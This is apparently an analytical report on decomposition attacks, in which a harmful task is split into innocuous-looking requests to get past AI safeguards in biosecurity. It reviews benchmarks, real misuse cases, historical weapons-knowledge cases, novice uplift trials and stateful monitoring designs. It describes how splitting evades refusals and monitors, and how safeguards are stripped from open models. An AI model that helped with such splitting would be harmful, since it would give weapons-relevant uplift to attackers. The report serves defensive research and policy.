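| Claude Opus 5 | 96.4% | 0% | 14.6% | 42.7% |
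| GLM-5.3 | 89.7% | 2.8% | 5.5% | 53.0% |

The last three models are from 2026, and splitting still worked on them about half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol completed fewer split tasks than the older GPT-5, but refusals explained only part of the difference. Across all seven models, at least two-thirds of the failures on split tasks were errors in carrying out the work. After reviewing the records, Kothamasu and colleagues attributed the newer models' lower scores to overthinking. Developers can't rely on overthinking as a safeguard, because the next model may not have the same problem.

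DecompBench avoids the weaknesses of multiple choice but has others. The researchers ran each of these four models only once. Splitting a long task makes it easier as well as less suspicious, and the study doesn't fully separate the two effects. As a control, the researchers gave the whole tasks to a weak model with its refusals removed, and it completed none. They didn't report giving it the split versions, so we don't know how many of those needed a strong model. The refusal figures are more solid, and they show that these models mostly refuse a whole task in one request but usually don't refuse when it is split.

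A second study, *Magnet* (2026), compared harmful requests made in a single turn, over several turns of a conversation, and across separate sessions. Splitting worked on many families of models but didn't meaningfully raise success on GPT-5.4 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. Brown and colleagues, however, had raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 65% to as much as 82% by splitting. The two studies used different tasks, which may explain the different results. Since the same model can look resistant in one test and vulnerable in another, a developer shouldn't rely much on a good result from a single benchmark.

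In biology, *Divide, Consult, Conquer* (Russinovich, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) reported that an unguarded open model's written answers scored higher when it had help from guarded models of 2026, although more than half of the total improvement came without that help. Another AI model scored the answers. AI judges are convenient for long answers with no single correct option, but *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026), which also relied on them, warns that they do not replace validation by people.

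Neither the fifty biology questions nor DecompBench tested Fable 5, whose broad lock might make splitting less effective. To test this properly, specialists would have to mark every set of requests that would complete each task, and researchers would then count how many of those sets the classifier leaves fully unlocked.

### Reported misuse

Developers and police have described real cases in which someone split harmful work into requests that each looked innocuous. The best-known cases did not involve biology.

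In January 2025, a man detonated a bomb in a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel. One person died and seven were injured. Police said he had used ChatGPT to help plan the attack. According to Brown and colleagues, who cite press reports, he asked for separate pieces of information and didn't directly ask how to build a bomb. These requests don't show whether he was trying to avoid a refusal, because people normally ask a chatbot about one thing at a time.

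The espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 is a clearer case of deliberate splitting. The attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to break into computer systems. According to Brown and colleagues' summary of Anthropic's report, the attackers divided the intrusions into many requests that each seemed plausible in isolation, and kept the work going across sessions. Anthropic identified and banned the accounts involved. In its report, Anthropic doesn't specify how the attackers divided the activity between identities.

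In a less dramatic example, OpenAI reported in February 2025 that people applying for jobs under false identities had used its models at each step of recruitment. An honest applicant might ask for the same help, so the fraud was visible only in the pattern across requests.

These cases show that people do spread harmful projects over ordinary-looking requests, but not how often. The known cases involve people who got caught or carried out an attack, and someone who tried splitting and gave up would probably leave no public trace. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* notes that estimating how common splitting is would require providers' logs, which are privacy-sensitive and which its researchers couldn't get.

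## What do past cases show about assembling weapons knowledge from open sources?

People tried to piece together weapons knowledge from scattered sources long before chatbots. The nuclear cases are evidence of whether outsiders can work out a secret from public material, while the chemical and biological cases are better evidence of what happens when someone tries to use such knowledge.

### The Nth Country Experiment

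In the spring of 1964, the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, asked two physicists with new doctorates to design an atomic bomb without using any secret information. Four countries had tested a bomb by then, and the laboratory wanted to know how hard it would be for an "Nth" country to do the same. David Dobson and David Pipkorn began the work, Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966. The National Security Archive (2025) has posted the surviving reports, with most of the physics blacked out.

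The physicists could read any unclassified literature. They could also ask laboratory staff to run calculations and experiments using only open information. Dobson, Selden and Frank explain in *Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment* (1969) that every request and answer had to be in writing because a raised eyebrow might have given something away. Staff answered only what the physicists asked. James Frank, a Livermore weapons designer, compared the staff to a New Englander who confirms to a tourist that the road goes to Boston but doesn't mention that the tourist is heading the wrong way.

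Someone who splits a task across chatbot sessions gets much the same kind of help, with correct answers to narrow questions but no warning if they are the wrong questions. Dobson and Selden thought coming up with the right questions was a major part of the problem.

The work took nearly three years instead of the one the laboratory expected, though the physicists were part-time at first. It took about three person-years in total, almost half of which went into writing it up. In April 1967, the laboratory told the physicists to assume that their device had been tested and gave them the results. The overseeing committee held a small party with a cake that read "Welcome to the Club", suggesting that it considered the design a success.

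Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, doubted that the design was any good, because the laboratory's own critique found that its detailed calculations disagreed with two of the physicists' figures and that their confidence in the expected yield seemed unwarranted. He concluded that there was no evidence of success. The 1969 report, which became public later, weakens that conclusion, because Frank states in it that the experiment succeeded. According to Dobson's recollection decades later, Frank also told the physicists that the bomb would have been "on the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima". The technical grounds for Frank's verdict are still blacked out, so outsiders can't check it and can say little more than that weapons specialists found the design credible.

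A credible design is also a long way from a weapon. The physicists produced theirs with a library, a computer and time, but the experiment left out engineering and fabrication, as well as production of the nuclear material, which Frank called the first major technical problem. An appendix to the laboratory's summary report estimated that plants to make the material would cost about $60 million in the dollars of the time, plus $10 million a year to run with several hundred staff.

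The three physicists had no training in the specialist fields that bomb design draws on, but Frank put them all in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. When someone asked whether any three physicists could have done it, he suggested not. Unlike the wartime designers at Los Alamos, they also knew from the start that a bomb could be built. The experiment therefore supports the fairly narrow claim that very able people from a neighbouring field can assemble a design that experts take seriously, given years and a source of reliable answers.

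### A journalist and the hydrogen bomb

In 1979 Howard Morland, a freelance writer and former Air Force pilot who opposed nuclear weapons, finished an article for *The Progressive*, a political magazine, on how a hydrogen bomb works. Kirkus Reviews (1981), discussing his later book, listed his sources as encyclopedia articles, basic college physics books, technical articles, interviews with scientists and officially approved visits to weapons plants. The interviews and visits let him ask follow-up questions, which he couldn't do with published sources.

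The magazine sent a copy of the article to the Department of Energy and asked it to check the article's technical accuracy. Officials replied that a significant portion was secret and offered to help rewrite it. The magazine refused, the government sued, and in March 1979 Judge Robert Warren blocked publication in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*

The government made the unusual claim that it could classify and censor public information if the assembled result threatened immediate, direct and irreparable harm. In the terms used here, it wanted to lock the aggregation while leaving the parts unlocked. Warren's ruling did not rest on that claim alone, because he also identified concepts in the article that he could not find in public sources. Hans Bethe, a physicist who had helped design the first atomic bombs, had sworn that the ideas were absent from the open literature, but the defendants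 said that any diligent reader could find them there.

Warren also stressed that Morland had needed enough expertise to tell relevant information from irrelevant, and that "the right questions had to be asked". He said the article was "probably not" a do-it-yourself guide, because building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industrial base and a team of resourceful scientists. But he worried that a medium-sized country could use it to avoid failed approaches and build a bomb sooner. Only five countries had hydrogen bombs at the time, some twenty-six years after the first American test.

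The lawsuit itself revealed information about the accuracy of Morland's article. Readers of the article alone could not have told whether he had got it right. Then a federal court announced that it contained vital concepts, and that no correct description of the American design existed in public. Designers of database auditors worried about the same problem on a much smaller scale, because refusing to answer a query can itself reveal information.

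The injunction lasted about six months. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, physicists at a government laboratory wrote to a senator listing published sources that revealed the secret. The Department of Energy classified their letter, but seven newspapers printed it. A private citizen, Charles Hansen, then described the secret in another letter, which one newspaper published and others threatened to publish. The government gave up the case, and Morland's article appeared in November.

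More than one person could therefore put the pieces together, at least once the lawsuit had made it known that there was something to find. It is much less clear that this changed anything. India has since claimed to have tested a hydrogen bomb in 1998, and North Korea has claimed tests from 2016 onwards, but no public evidence connects either programme to a magazine article. Officials have also become more relaxed, or perhaps more realistic, about publication. *H-Bomb History Published Over Government Objections* (Federation of American Scientists, 2015) reports that they asked for extensive changes to the physicist Kenneth Ford's 2015 history of the hydrogen bomb but didn't try to stop him from publishing it. A newspaper story about the dispute made the book sell well.

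### Secret wholes made of public parts

Someone who heard Dobson and Selden's briefing remarked that its classification level was "Unclassified-Restricted Data". Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about nuclear weapons design is Restricted Data no matter who produces it or what sources they use, a principle lawyers call "born secret". The three physicists needed security clearances because the law would treat their conclusions as secret.

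Outside the nuclear field, the American rule is narrower. Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, lets officials classify a compilation of individually unclassified items only if it reveals an additional association or relationship that meets the standards for classification and that the separate items do not already reveal. A document can therefore be marked secret even if every paragraph in it is marked unclassified.

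The order comes closer than most rules to what a capability-level partition needs, because it applies to combinations of information. But it covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls. An official can use it to stop an agency from releasing a dangerous compilation, but it gives no power over a private person who makes the same compilation from a library and a few phone calls. An AI developer is in a similar position once a user has the answers to A and B and can combine them.

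A related idea, the mosaic theory, holds that a government agency may withhold a document that is harmless on its own because a hostile intelligence service could combine it with others. US agencies use the theory to refuse requests under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone ask for federal records but allows agencies to withhold those that would damage national security. American courts have accepted versions of this argument since the 1970s. In 2003 a federal appeals court in Washington relied on it when it let the government withhold the names of hundreds of people detained after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The government had argued that a full list could help terrorists work out how the investigation was going.

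The best-known criticism is *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act* (2005), by the legal scholar David Pozen. He accepted that the theory is basically sound, since intelligence services do work this way, but objected to how agencies use it. Nobody outside the government can show that a given document would *not* complete someone's mosaic, so the claim can't be falsified, and judges tend to defer to it. It can therefore justify withholding almost anything. Another appeals court had made a similar complaint in 2002, when the government used the theory to close deportation hearings and the judges could see no limit to the argument.

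Pozen's objection also applies to AI in biology. A developer who restricts access to each part because a user might already have the others is applying the mosaic theory, and could use it to justify restricting most of biology.

The executive order is less open to this abuse because officials must be able to say what the compilation reveals. A developer could similarly identify an actual set of pieces that together provide the dangerous capability before restricting any one of them. That wouldn't settle every case, but it would give a specialist reviewer a specific claim to dispute.

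### Four disputes over published biology

Biology has no born-secret rule, which would classify information from the moment it is created. A 1985 presidential directive says the results of fundamental research should stay unrestricted as far as possible, and should be controlled through classification where national security requires it. In practice, most biology is open, and arguments start when a journal is about to publish a paper.

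In its brief in the *Progressive* case, which Warren summarised, the Federation of American Scientists suggested that genetic engineering might one day reveal means of destruction that nobody should publish but that the public would badly need to discuss. Four disputes since then have come close to fitting that description.

| Research | Published | What critics or reviewers feared | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
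| Mousepox, altered in Australia during work on pest control | 2001 | A reader could apply an unexpected finding to a related human virus | Published in full |
| 1918 influenza, reconstructed in the United States | 2005 | A reader could combine two papers that appeared in different journals in the same week | A US advisory board supported publication |
| H5N1 bird flu, made transmissible between mammals by teams in the Netherlands and the United States | 2012 | A skilled reader could repeat the work from the methods sections | The board asked for cuts, then reversed itself |
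| Horsepox, recreated in Canada | 2018 | A reader could transfer the approach to a related human virus | The journal's dual-use committee approved it |

The 1918 papers are the clearest example of a fear of aggregation, since the worry was about what a reader could learn from the two papers together. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel the US government had set up the year before, reviewed the work and judged that its value for public health outweighed the risk. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the computer scientist Bill Joy, however, wrote in the *New York Times* that releasing the virus's genetic sequence was extremely foolish.

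The H5N1 dispute is the closest case, because officials tried to create an access tier. In December 2011 the board recommended that the two teams publish their conclusions without the details that would let others repeat the experiments. Only researchers with a legitimate need would receive the full versions. Somebody then had to decide who qualified, who would check them, and how to stop the details from spreading once hundreds of people had them. Export-control and freedom-of-information laws added further complications. Participants at a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 concluded that no workable system could be ready in time and favoured full publication after a delay. In March the board reviewed revised manuscripts and reversed its recommendation, unanimously for one paper and by twelve votes to six for the other.

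An AI company can control access more easily than a journal, which can't take back a methods section once it's published. The company runs the service that provides the answers, so it can check users' identities before giving them access and cut them off later.

No publicly known attack has drawn on any of the four studies. That is mildly reassuring after so many years, but it is weak evidence that the papers are safe. Few people have the skill to use such a paper, and very few of those want to hurt anyone, so we would expect no attacks even if the papers were dangerous. Established specialists carried out all four studies, which therefore show what experts could do. Other experts feared what a reader might do next, but none of the studies tested whether a reader could do it.

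### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese apocalyptic cult Aum Shinrikyo ran what Bleek, in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, calls the most extensive biological weapons programme yet discovered outside a state. By 1995 the cult had about 10,000 members and some two dozen properties in Japan. Bleek says it was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons, while Bergen (2026), writing for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, says it had access to hundreds of millions in donations. The head of the biological programme had a degree in agricultural and veterinary medicine and had gone on to doctoral studies in virology. Another senior member was a medical doctor.

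The cult worked on two biological agents, on and off, from 1990 to 1993. It produced material by the ton and released it from trucks and a rooftop in and around Tokyo. As far as anyone knows, the releases harmed no one. Cult members who accidentally exposed themselves didn't fall ill either. Bleek thinks the cult probably never had a dangerous organism, and that several other obstacles would have stopped it if it had.

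Aum Shinrikyo had more success with chemical weapons than with biological ones. The cult made a nerve agent and killed people with it more than once. The worst attack, on the Tokyo subway on 20 March 1995, killed 13 people and injured more than 5,500, according to Zanders's *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*. Bergen emphasises how small the death toll was for an attack in a crowded, enclosed space by a group with so much money and scientific talent. The attack was a catastrophe for the city, even though it fell far short of what the cult wanted.

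Aum Shinrikyo's chemical weapons programme partly worked, but its biological programme failed completely. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, led a team that interviewed imprisoned members of the cult and published its findings in a report, later updated as *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012). At the launch of the first edition, Danzig explained that a properly trained chemist can follow the recipe, while growing bacteria takes a hands-on feel (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). The cult's virologist lacked this tacit knowledge for bacteria.

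The explanation is plausible, but Aum was also very incompetent. Its leaders looked into earthquake machines, lost interest quickly, put too little effort into technical problems, and started mass production without evidence that they had anything worth producing. Bleek therefore finds the case both reassuring and worrying, since a more careful group might avoid many of these mistakes.

Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, think that people are too reassured by the need for tacit knowledge. They point to the Norwegian extremist who carried out complex chemical work to build a bomb. He is a fair counterexample to the idea that amateurs can't put instructions into practice, but his work was again in chemistry, not biology. Although his manifesto also recommended biological weapons, Bleek notes that no evidence has emerged that he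 ever obtained one or could have made one.

Bleek counts only one other known non-state attempt of the same kind as Aum's, the letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001. The FBI concluded that a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory sent them, but he died before he could stand trial. If the FBI is right, the only non-state biological attack of this type known to have killed anyone was carried out by a specialist with legitimate access. He would not have needed to assemble anything from open sources, and he would presumably have qualified for a vetted tier.

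### States with money and documents

Some governments also struggled, despite having far more money and time than Aum. The Soviet Union ran the largest biological weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of staff. It produced weapons, and an accidental release at Sverdlovsk in 1979 killed at least 66 people. But progress could be slow even when the knowledge already existed on paper. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), the political scientist Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes a Soviet plant in Kazakhstan that needed years to reproduce an older site's results, despite receiving documents and experienced staff from it. Iraq's programme, which ran from the mid-1980s to 1991, filled bombs and missile warheads that UN inspectors later judged to be crude.

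*Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* concludes from this kind of history that analysts overrate written knowledge. According to the paper, a programme also has to fit the stages of development together and build an organisation that lasts. If so, a user who has combined A, B and C has done only the part of the work that can be written down.

This is only partly reassuring, because state programmes needed reliable weapons in quantity for use in war, along with safety procedures and a chain of command. A terrorist might settle for something small and unreliable. Wellerstein makes the same point about the Nth Country Experiment, whose designers aimed for a militarily significant yield, although a far smaller explosion in the wrong place would satisfy a terrorist.

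### Which cases support the fear?

The two nuclear cases support the fear of aggregation, at least where knowledge is concerned. In both, people with no access to secrets produced something that government specialists treated as secret. The *Progressive* affair is more worrying because Morland had no doctorate in physics, and because restricting access to his result afterward did no lasting good.

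Aum's biological work and the slow state programmes are evidence that assembling the knowledge for a weapon doesn't readily lead to a working one. Aum's chemical attacks are a partial exception, since they killed people. The four published studies are weak evidence either way. History therefore gives AI developers good reason to expect that some people can piece together knowledge that a partition is meant to keep apart. It gives less reason to expect that many of them would get further, at least in biology and with the help available at the time. That help was limited in ways that matter here, since Morland's encyclopedia, for example, couldn't answer questions about why something hadn't worked.

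These are also only the cases that came to light, which is a serious problem when there are so few. Aum's failures nearly escaped notice. Neighbours complained of a foul smell in 1993 and the police collected samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack two years later. Japanese investigators cared more about the chemical programme because it had caused casualties, and apparently no one questioned the key members closely about the biology until Danzig's team did. Had the cult stopped in 1994, its biological programme might have left no public record. Smaller groups have presumably tried, failed and given up unnoticed, and their absence from the record makes success look more common than it is.

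The record also omits successes that stayed secret, which distorts it in the opposite direction. The Soviet programme grew for years after the Soviet Union signed the treaty banning such weapons, and Western governments grasped its scale only when a senior scientist defected in 1989. Someone who quietly assembled a dangerous design from open sources would be even harder to find, because there would be no factories to photograph and no staff to defect. The two gaps in the record may not cancel out, and nobody knows which is larger.

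## How much must the person who splits the task already know?

A person who splits a locked task must plan the parts, get an answer to each one, spot the wrong answers and join the right ones, and then carry out the work. A model with everything unlocked could help with all of this. When the tier is locked, the model refuses the whole task and gives none of that help, and splitting the task recovers only some of it.

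| Job | Help from a fully unlocked model | Help left after splitting |
|---|---|---|
| Planning the parts | Proposes the parts and their order | None from the guarded model |
| Getting each answer | Full | Full, for every unlocked part |
| Checking and joining | Compares each part with the goal | Checks a part alone, but not its fit with the rest |
| Carrying out the work | Advises on the whole project | Advises on single problems |

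How much splitting helps an attacker therefore depends on what was stopping them. It can supply a missing answer, but an attacker who lacked a sound plan or hands-on skill will probably still lack it afterwards.

### Knowing what to ask for

One argument against worrying about task splitting is that it takes expertise the attacker lacks. Someone who can already list the subtasks has done a large part of the work, as the physicists in the Nth Country Experiment found, so splitting works best for people who have little need of it.

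The usual reply is that a second model can do the planning. This model must be unguarded, but it can be weaker than the guarded one, because listing the parts of a job may be easier than doing them. Unguarded models are also easy to get. Steph Guerra, who leads work on AI and biotechnology at RAND, a US research institute, says her team found it trivial and cheap to strip the safeguards from capable models that anyone can download. In benchmarks, weak helper models have split test questions well enough to get useful answers from guarded models, which suggests that the reply is at least partly right.

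An unguarded model that can reliably list the parts of a task may also know most of the answers. If its list is unreliable, it may leave a gap that a novice won't see. Splitting is most dangerous between these two cases, when the unguarded model can name the parts but can't supply them. Nobody has measured how wide that range is in biology, and it shifts whenever guarded or unguarded models improve.

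There is better evidence that models help people plan when they can see the whole goal. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes trials in which participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. (LLMs, or large language models, are the AI behind chatbots.) Some participants had only the internet, while others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Biodefence experts graded the plans, and those written with Claude 4 models scored much higher and had fewer critical failures. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares human trials and lists the gain as 2.53-fold with Claude Opus 4 and 1.70-fold with the smaller Sonnet 4. A similarly designed 2023 experiment with older models found no significant difference.

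Someone who splits a task can't get this kind of help from the guarded model, because they can't show it the goal. They would have to get it from an unguarded model.

AI agents may reduce the burden further. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, from the AI governance research group GovAI, reports that agents can increasingly run some biological design workflows by themselves, where earlier models could only explain how to use the tools. An agent that passes results from one step to the next does some of the work of connecting them, which a novice would find difficult. Because the agent handles more of the task, a safeguard monitoring it is also more likely to recognise the steps' combined purpose. An attacker who used an unguarded agent to connect the steps would get the same help without that added chance of detection.

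### Skill that instructions leave out

Tacit knowledge matters most in the fourth job, carrying out the work. Anthropic's post distinguishes two kinds. One is skill that is hard to put into words, such as noticing a slight visual cue that a reaction is ready. The other is received wisdom, the things everyone in a laboratory knows but nobody wrote in the instructions. A baker has both, since she can tell by touch when the dough is right and knows that the oven runs hot.

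Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who described the Soviet plant that struggled to repeat another site's results, and Kathleen Vogel, who also studies weapons programmes, have argued that such skill belongs to teams as well as individuals. People learn it by working beside others who have it, and documents leave much of it out. If they are right, someone with a complete set of correct answers may still lack the skilled team needed to use them, which fits the record of Aum Shinrikyo and several state programmes.

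A task can also come to need less skill. A kit, for example, can remove a step that required skill, even though it doesn't teach that skill to the user. In 2014, *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* challenged the idea that amateur biologists working at home would offer terrorists ready-made knowledge and tools. Jonathan Tucker, one of the experts it disputed, had predicted that the field's reagents and tools would eventually be sold as kits. Anthropic says that standard kits and cheaper materials have since lowered some practical barriers.

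In a 2025 paper, Brent and McKelvey argued that much of what people call tacit knowledge can be put into words, and that AI models already do this. They reported that models could accurately guide a user through a demanding laboratory procedure. This is good evidence that models have absorbed a lot of received wisdom, but weaker evidence about skill, because Brent and McKelvey assessed the guidance and didn't watch a beginner try to follow it.

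Anthropic ran a small version of that test in 2024. Eight people carried out basic laboratory procedures, some with Claude and some with only the internet. Claude made no visible difference, but everyone did surprisingly well, which led Anthropic to suggest that tacit knowledge may be less of a bottleneck than many people think. The trial was too small and the procedures too easy to support firm conclusions.

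### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test so far, a randomised trial. In the summer of 2025, 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, worked in a laboratory in Massachusetts for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Half had only the internet, and the other half also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The five tasks used harmless materials but together resembled the work of producing a virus.

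The researchers gave participants only a goal for each task, with no teacher or written method. Participants had to choose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

| Outcome | Internet only (76 people) | Internet and models (77 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |
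| Completed the cell-culture task | 55.3% | 68.8% |

The first row shows the trial's primary outcome. The difference was five people against four, which gives no sign that models helped. The cell-culture difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, although the group with models also succeeded about six days sooner on average.

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also pooled the five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that a person with AI was about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes a modestly lower chance of success, no effect and a more than doubled chance. They chose this analysis after seeing the low completion rates, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they had planned.

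The trial was also less sensitive than its size suggests. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40% on the core tasks. At the rates they observed, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The lack of a significant difference therefore means that a very large effect is unlikely, but a moderate one is quite possible.

*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) describes a survey of 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction. Hong and colleagues' paper gives the forecasts as 12% with the internet and 27% with models. The forecasters overestimated how well both groups would do, and overestimated the help from AI by more.

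The models in the trial had no safety classifiers switched on, and the participants had no need to hide their goal. A novice who split a locked task perfectly would get roughly the help that these participants had from the start. The trial therefore gives a rough upper limit on how much splitting could have helped a typical novice with the models of mid-2025. That limit is lower than many people feared, though a more practised user, or one with better tools around the model, might exceed it.

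### Fifty-seven novices at a computer

A study published the same month, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), seems to point the other way. The study, from the AI testing company Scale AI and the biosecurity group SecureBio, gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with models beat those with only the internet on seven of eight sets of problems. The novices with models also beat experts on three of the four sets that experts had attempted.

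The headline figure, that models made novices 4.16 times more accurate, is a ratio of odds. Accuracy itself rose from about 5% to a little over 17%, or roughly 3.4-fold. That is a big improvement, but the novices still got most answers wrong.

In the one set where models didn't help, participants had received the key scientific paper at the start. They scored 0.58 without models and 0.53 with them. The researchers think that with the paper in hand, participants had to read for the answers rather than search for them. If so, models help novices most when the novices can't find the right source, a problem they would also face when planning how to split a task. A mistake in the instructions makes this set less reliable than the others.

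Scale AI wrote in its summary of the study that nearly 90% of participants indicated "no meaningful barriers" to getting dual-use information, but the paper's results section reports that 89.6% gave no indication of difficulty in overcoming safeguards. The researchers drew such findings largely from participants' written comments, so a person who never mentioned safeguards could count towards the 89.6%. Some participants also had experience in testing language models. The figure suggests that the safeguards of mid-2025 rarely got in the way of these tasks, but it doesn't show that nine in ten novices could bypass a safeguard that blocked them. Those models also had nothing like Fable 5's broad restrictions.

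### Why both results can hold

The computer study mostly measured whether novices could get correct answers, while the laboratory trial measured whether they could turn answers into results. A model can help a lot with getting answers but much less with using them in the laboratory. Chance may also explain some of the gap between the two studies, because both estimates are imprecise.

The models' wrong answers are part of the explanation. One laboratory task required participants to pick the right materials, and the models often recommended the wrong ones. Participants with models sent in their first request sooner than those without, but were no more likely to arrive at a correct one.

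Zhang and colleagues found a similar weakness. When novices using models said they were 100% confident, their average score was only about 45%. Equally confident novices without models averaged about 35%, so the models did improve their judgement somewhat. The best model alone often beat the novices using models, scoring 0.49 to their 0.25 on one set of problems. The models could give good answers, but many participants asked for them badly or failed to recognise them. This is a serious handicap for someone splitting a task, who has to judge each part without being able to ask whether it suits the goal.

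Some of the laboratory work was also hard to convey in text. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, presumably because they could watch someone's hands. Participants who used the models more did no better at cell culture, and 40% of the model group never uploaded a photograph to a model.

METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, takes that last figure as a reason for caution. In its post, a researcher who helped to run the trial writes that many participants may have been slow to learn how to use AI well, and that nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate how much AI would help people outside them. With practice, people may get better at using models over the next few years even if the models don't change.

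People with some training may gain more from AI than novices. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that basic university training in biology lets users ask more precise questions and judge the answers, which are the skills needed to split a task. Hong and colleagues found no sign that earlier biology experience changed the benefit from AI, but they had excluded anyone with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory practice, so their trial was unlikely to detect such an effect. METR says that trials with experts will need different designs and will be harder to staff. Laboratory trials have therefore provided the least evidence about the people best able to split a task.

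### Trials with models from 2026

Both studies used models that developers have since replaced, and no laboratory trial of novices with 2026 models appears to be public. According to METR, the first study cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and developers launched four new frontier models while it was running. METR proposes running such trials about twice a year, separately from product launches.

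The newer evidence comes from planning exercises. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices drafted a plan with either Beam, Reflection's own model, or Kimi K3, which is already available for download. Graders checked each plan for 14 things it would need to work. Plans written with Beam scored lower, and fewer of them scored above zero. The trial helps show whether Beam adds to the risk from existing models. But because it compared only the two models, it can't show how much either helps beyond what novices could find on the internet, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. Reflection says it has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

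Anthropic has also reported that biologists with doctorates wrote markedly better plans with a 2026 model than with the internet alone, though none of the plans was fully workable. If that result holds up, it supports the suspicion that expertise and AI add to each other.

Automation could also weaken the tacit-knowledge barrier. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents in biology, includes a test in which an OpenAI model wrote a working protocol and ran it on a laboratory robot. The procedure was routine, and someone still had to own the robot and set it up. But a user's manual skill matters much less for the steps that a robot can handle.

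### Ten steps in a row

Even if AI gives only modest help with each step, the effect on a whole project could be large. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) complained that the field had no detailed model of how access to information changes the risk across the whole chain from planning to harm. A simple calculation shows why one is needed. Suppose a project has ten steps, all of which must succeed, and the steps are independent, meaning that success at one doesn't change the odds at another. The chance of finishing is then the chance for one step multiplied by itself ten times:

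| Chance at each step | Chance of completing all ten |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 90% |

An increase in the success rate at each step from 0.90 to 0.95 would be hard to detect in a trial of any single step, but it raises the chance of finishing all the steps by about 70%. So small, uncertain gains in trials of separate tasks don't rule out a considerable gain overall.

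A single hard step can keep a whole project's chance of success low. Suppose nine steps each succeed 95% of the time and the tenth only 10% of the time. The project then succeeds about 6% of the time, or about 4% if the nine easier steps each succeed 90% of the time. Even if splitting the task supplied perfect answers for those nine, the attacker would still have only a one-in-ten chance, because the tenth step requires practical skill. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones for a biological weapon, but the example shows why it matters which step a restriction covers.

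The assumption of independence is also wrong in several ways. People differ, and someone who is good at one step is probably good at the next. Suppose half of a group succeeds at each step 99% of the time and the other half 81%. The average is still 90%, but about 51% of the group would finish all ten steps, instead of 35%, and about 88% of the finishers would come from the better half.

Hong and colleagues expected some link between success on different tasks. The success rates they assumed for the internet group multiply to 13% for all three core tasks, but they allowed for a link between two of the tasks and planned for 18.8%. The link in their results looks stronger. Their published rates imply that 14 of the 76 people in the internet group completed one core task and 9 completed another. If the two were unrelated, one or two people would have completed both, but at least five did. In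 the group with models, about two would have completed both by chance, but at least four did. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a few able people account for most of the completed sequences. An average over all novices is a poor guide to what those few could do with a split task.

The simple calculation is also wrong when a person can retry a step. A step that works half the time will work at least once in five tries about 97% of the time, if the tries are independent. But the person has to notice each failure and know roughly what to change. Participants in the trial could try as often as they liked within the eight weeks, and most still didn't finish.

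Both of these effects raise the chance of success above the simple product. Mismatches between the parts, which splitting tends to hide, lower it. We can't learn from the laboratory trial how often novices would fail when joining the parts, because Hong and colleagues, partly for safety, never asked anyone to combine the tasks into one continuous piece of work.

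## Can monitoring a user's history catch a split task?

If one person asks for A, B and C from the same account, the AI company has a record of all three requests. A stateful safeguard, which also looks at earlier requests, could assess them together. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) treats this as the favourable case for the defender, because a monitor that can group all of an attacker's requests can block the one that completes the task. This section covers only cases where the company knows which requests come from which user, not those where people spread the parts over accounts it can't link.

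The company still has to decide what to keep and when to act on it. The main designs differ on both.

| Safeguard | What it stores | When it decides | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation classifier | The current conversation | While the model writes its answer | Some computing on every exchange |
| Running summary | Notes on the user's earlier requests | At each new message | One or two extra model calls per message |
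| Ledger | The capabilities each user has already received | Before the answer starts | A catalogue of dangerous combinations |
| Clustering | Groups of similar conversations | Later, when a group looks suspicious | Stored transcripts and reviewers' time |
| Retrieval | A numerical fingerprint of every request from every user | Before the answer starts | Fast memory that fills up with traffic |

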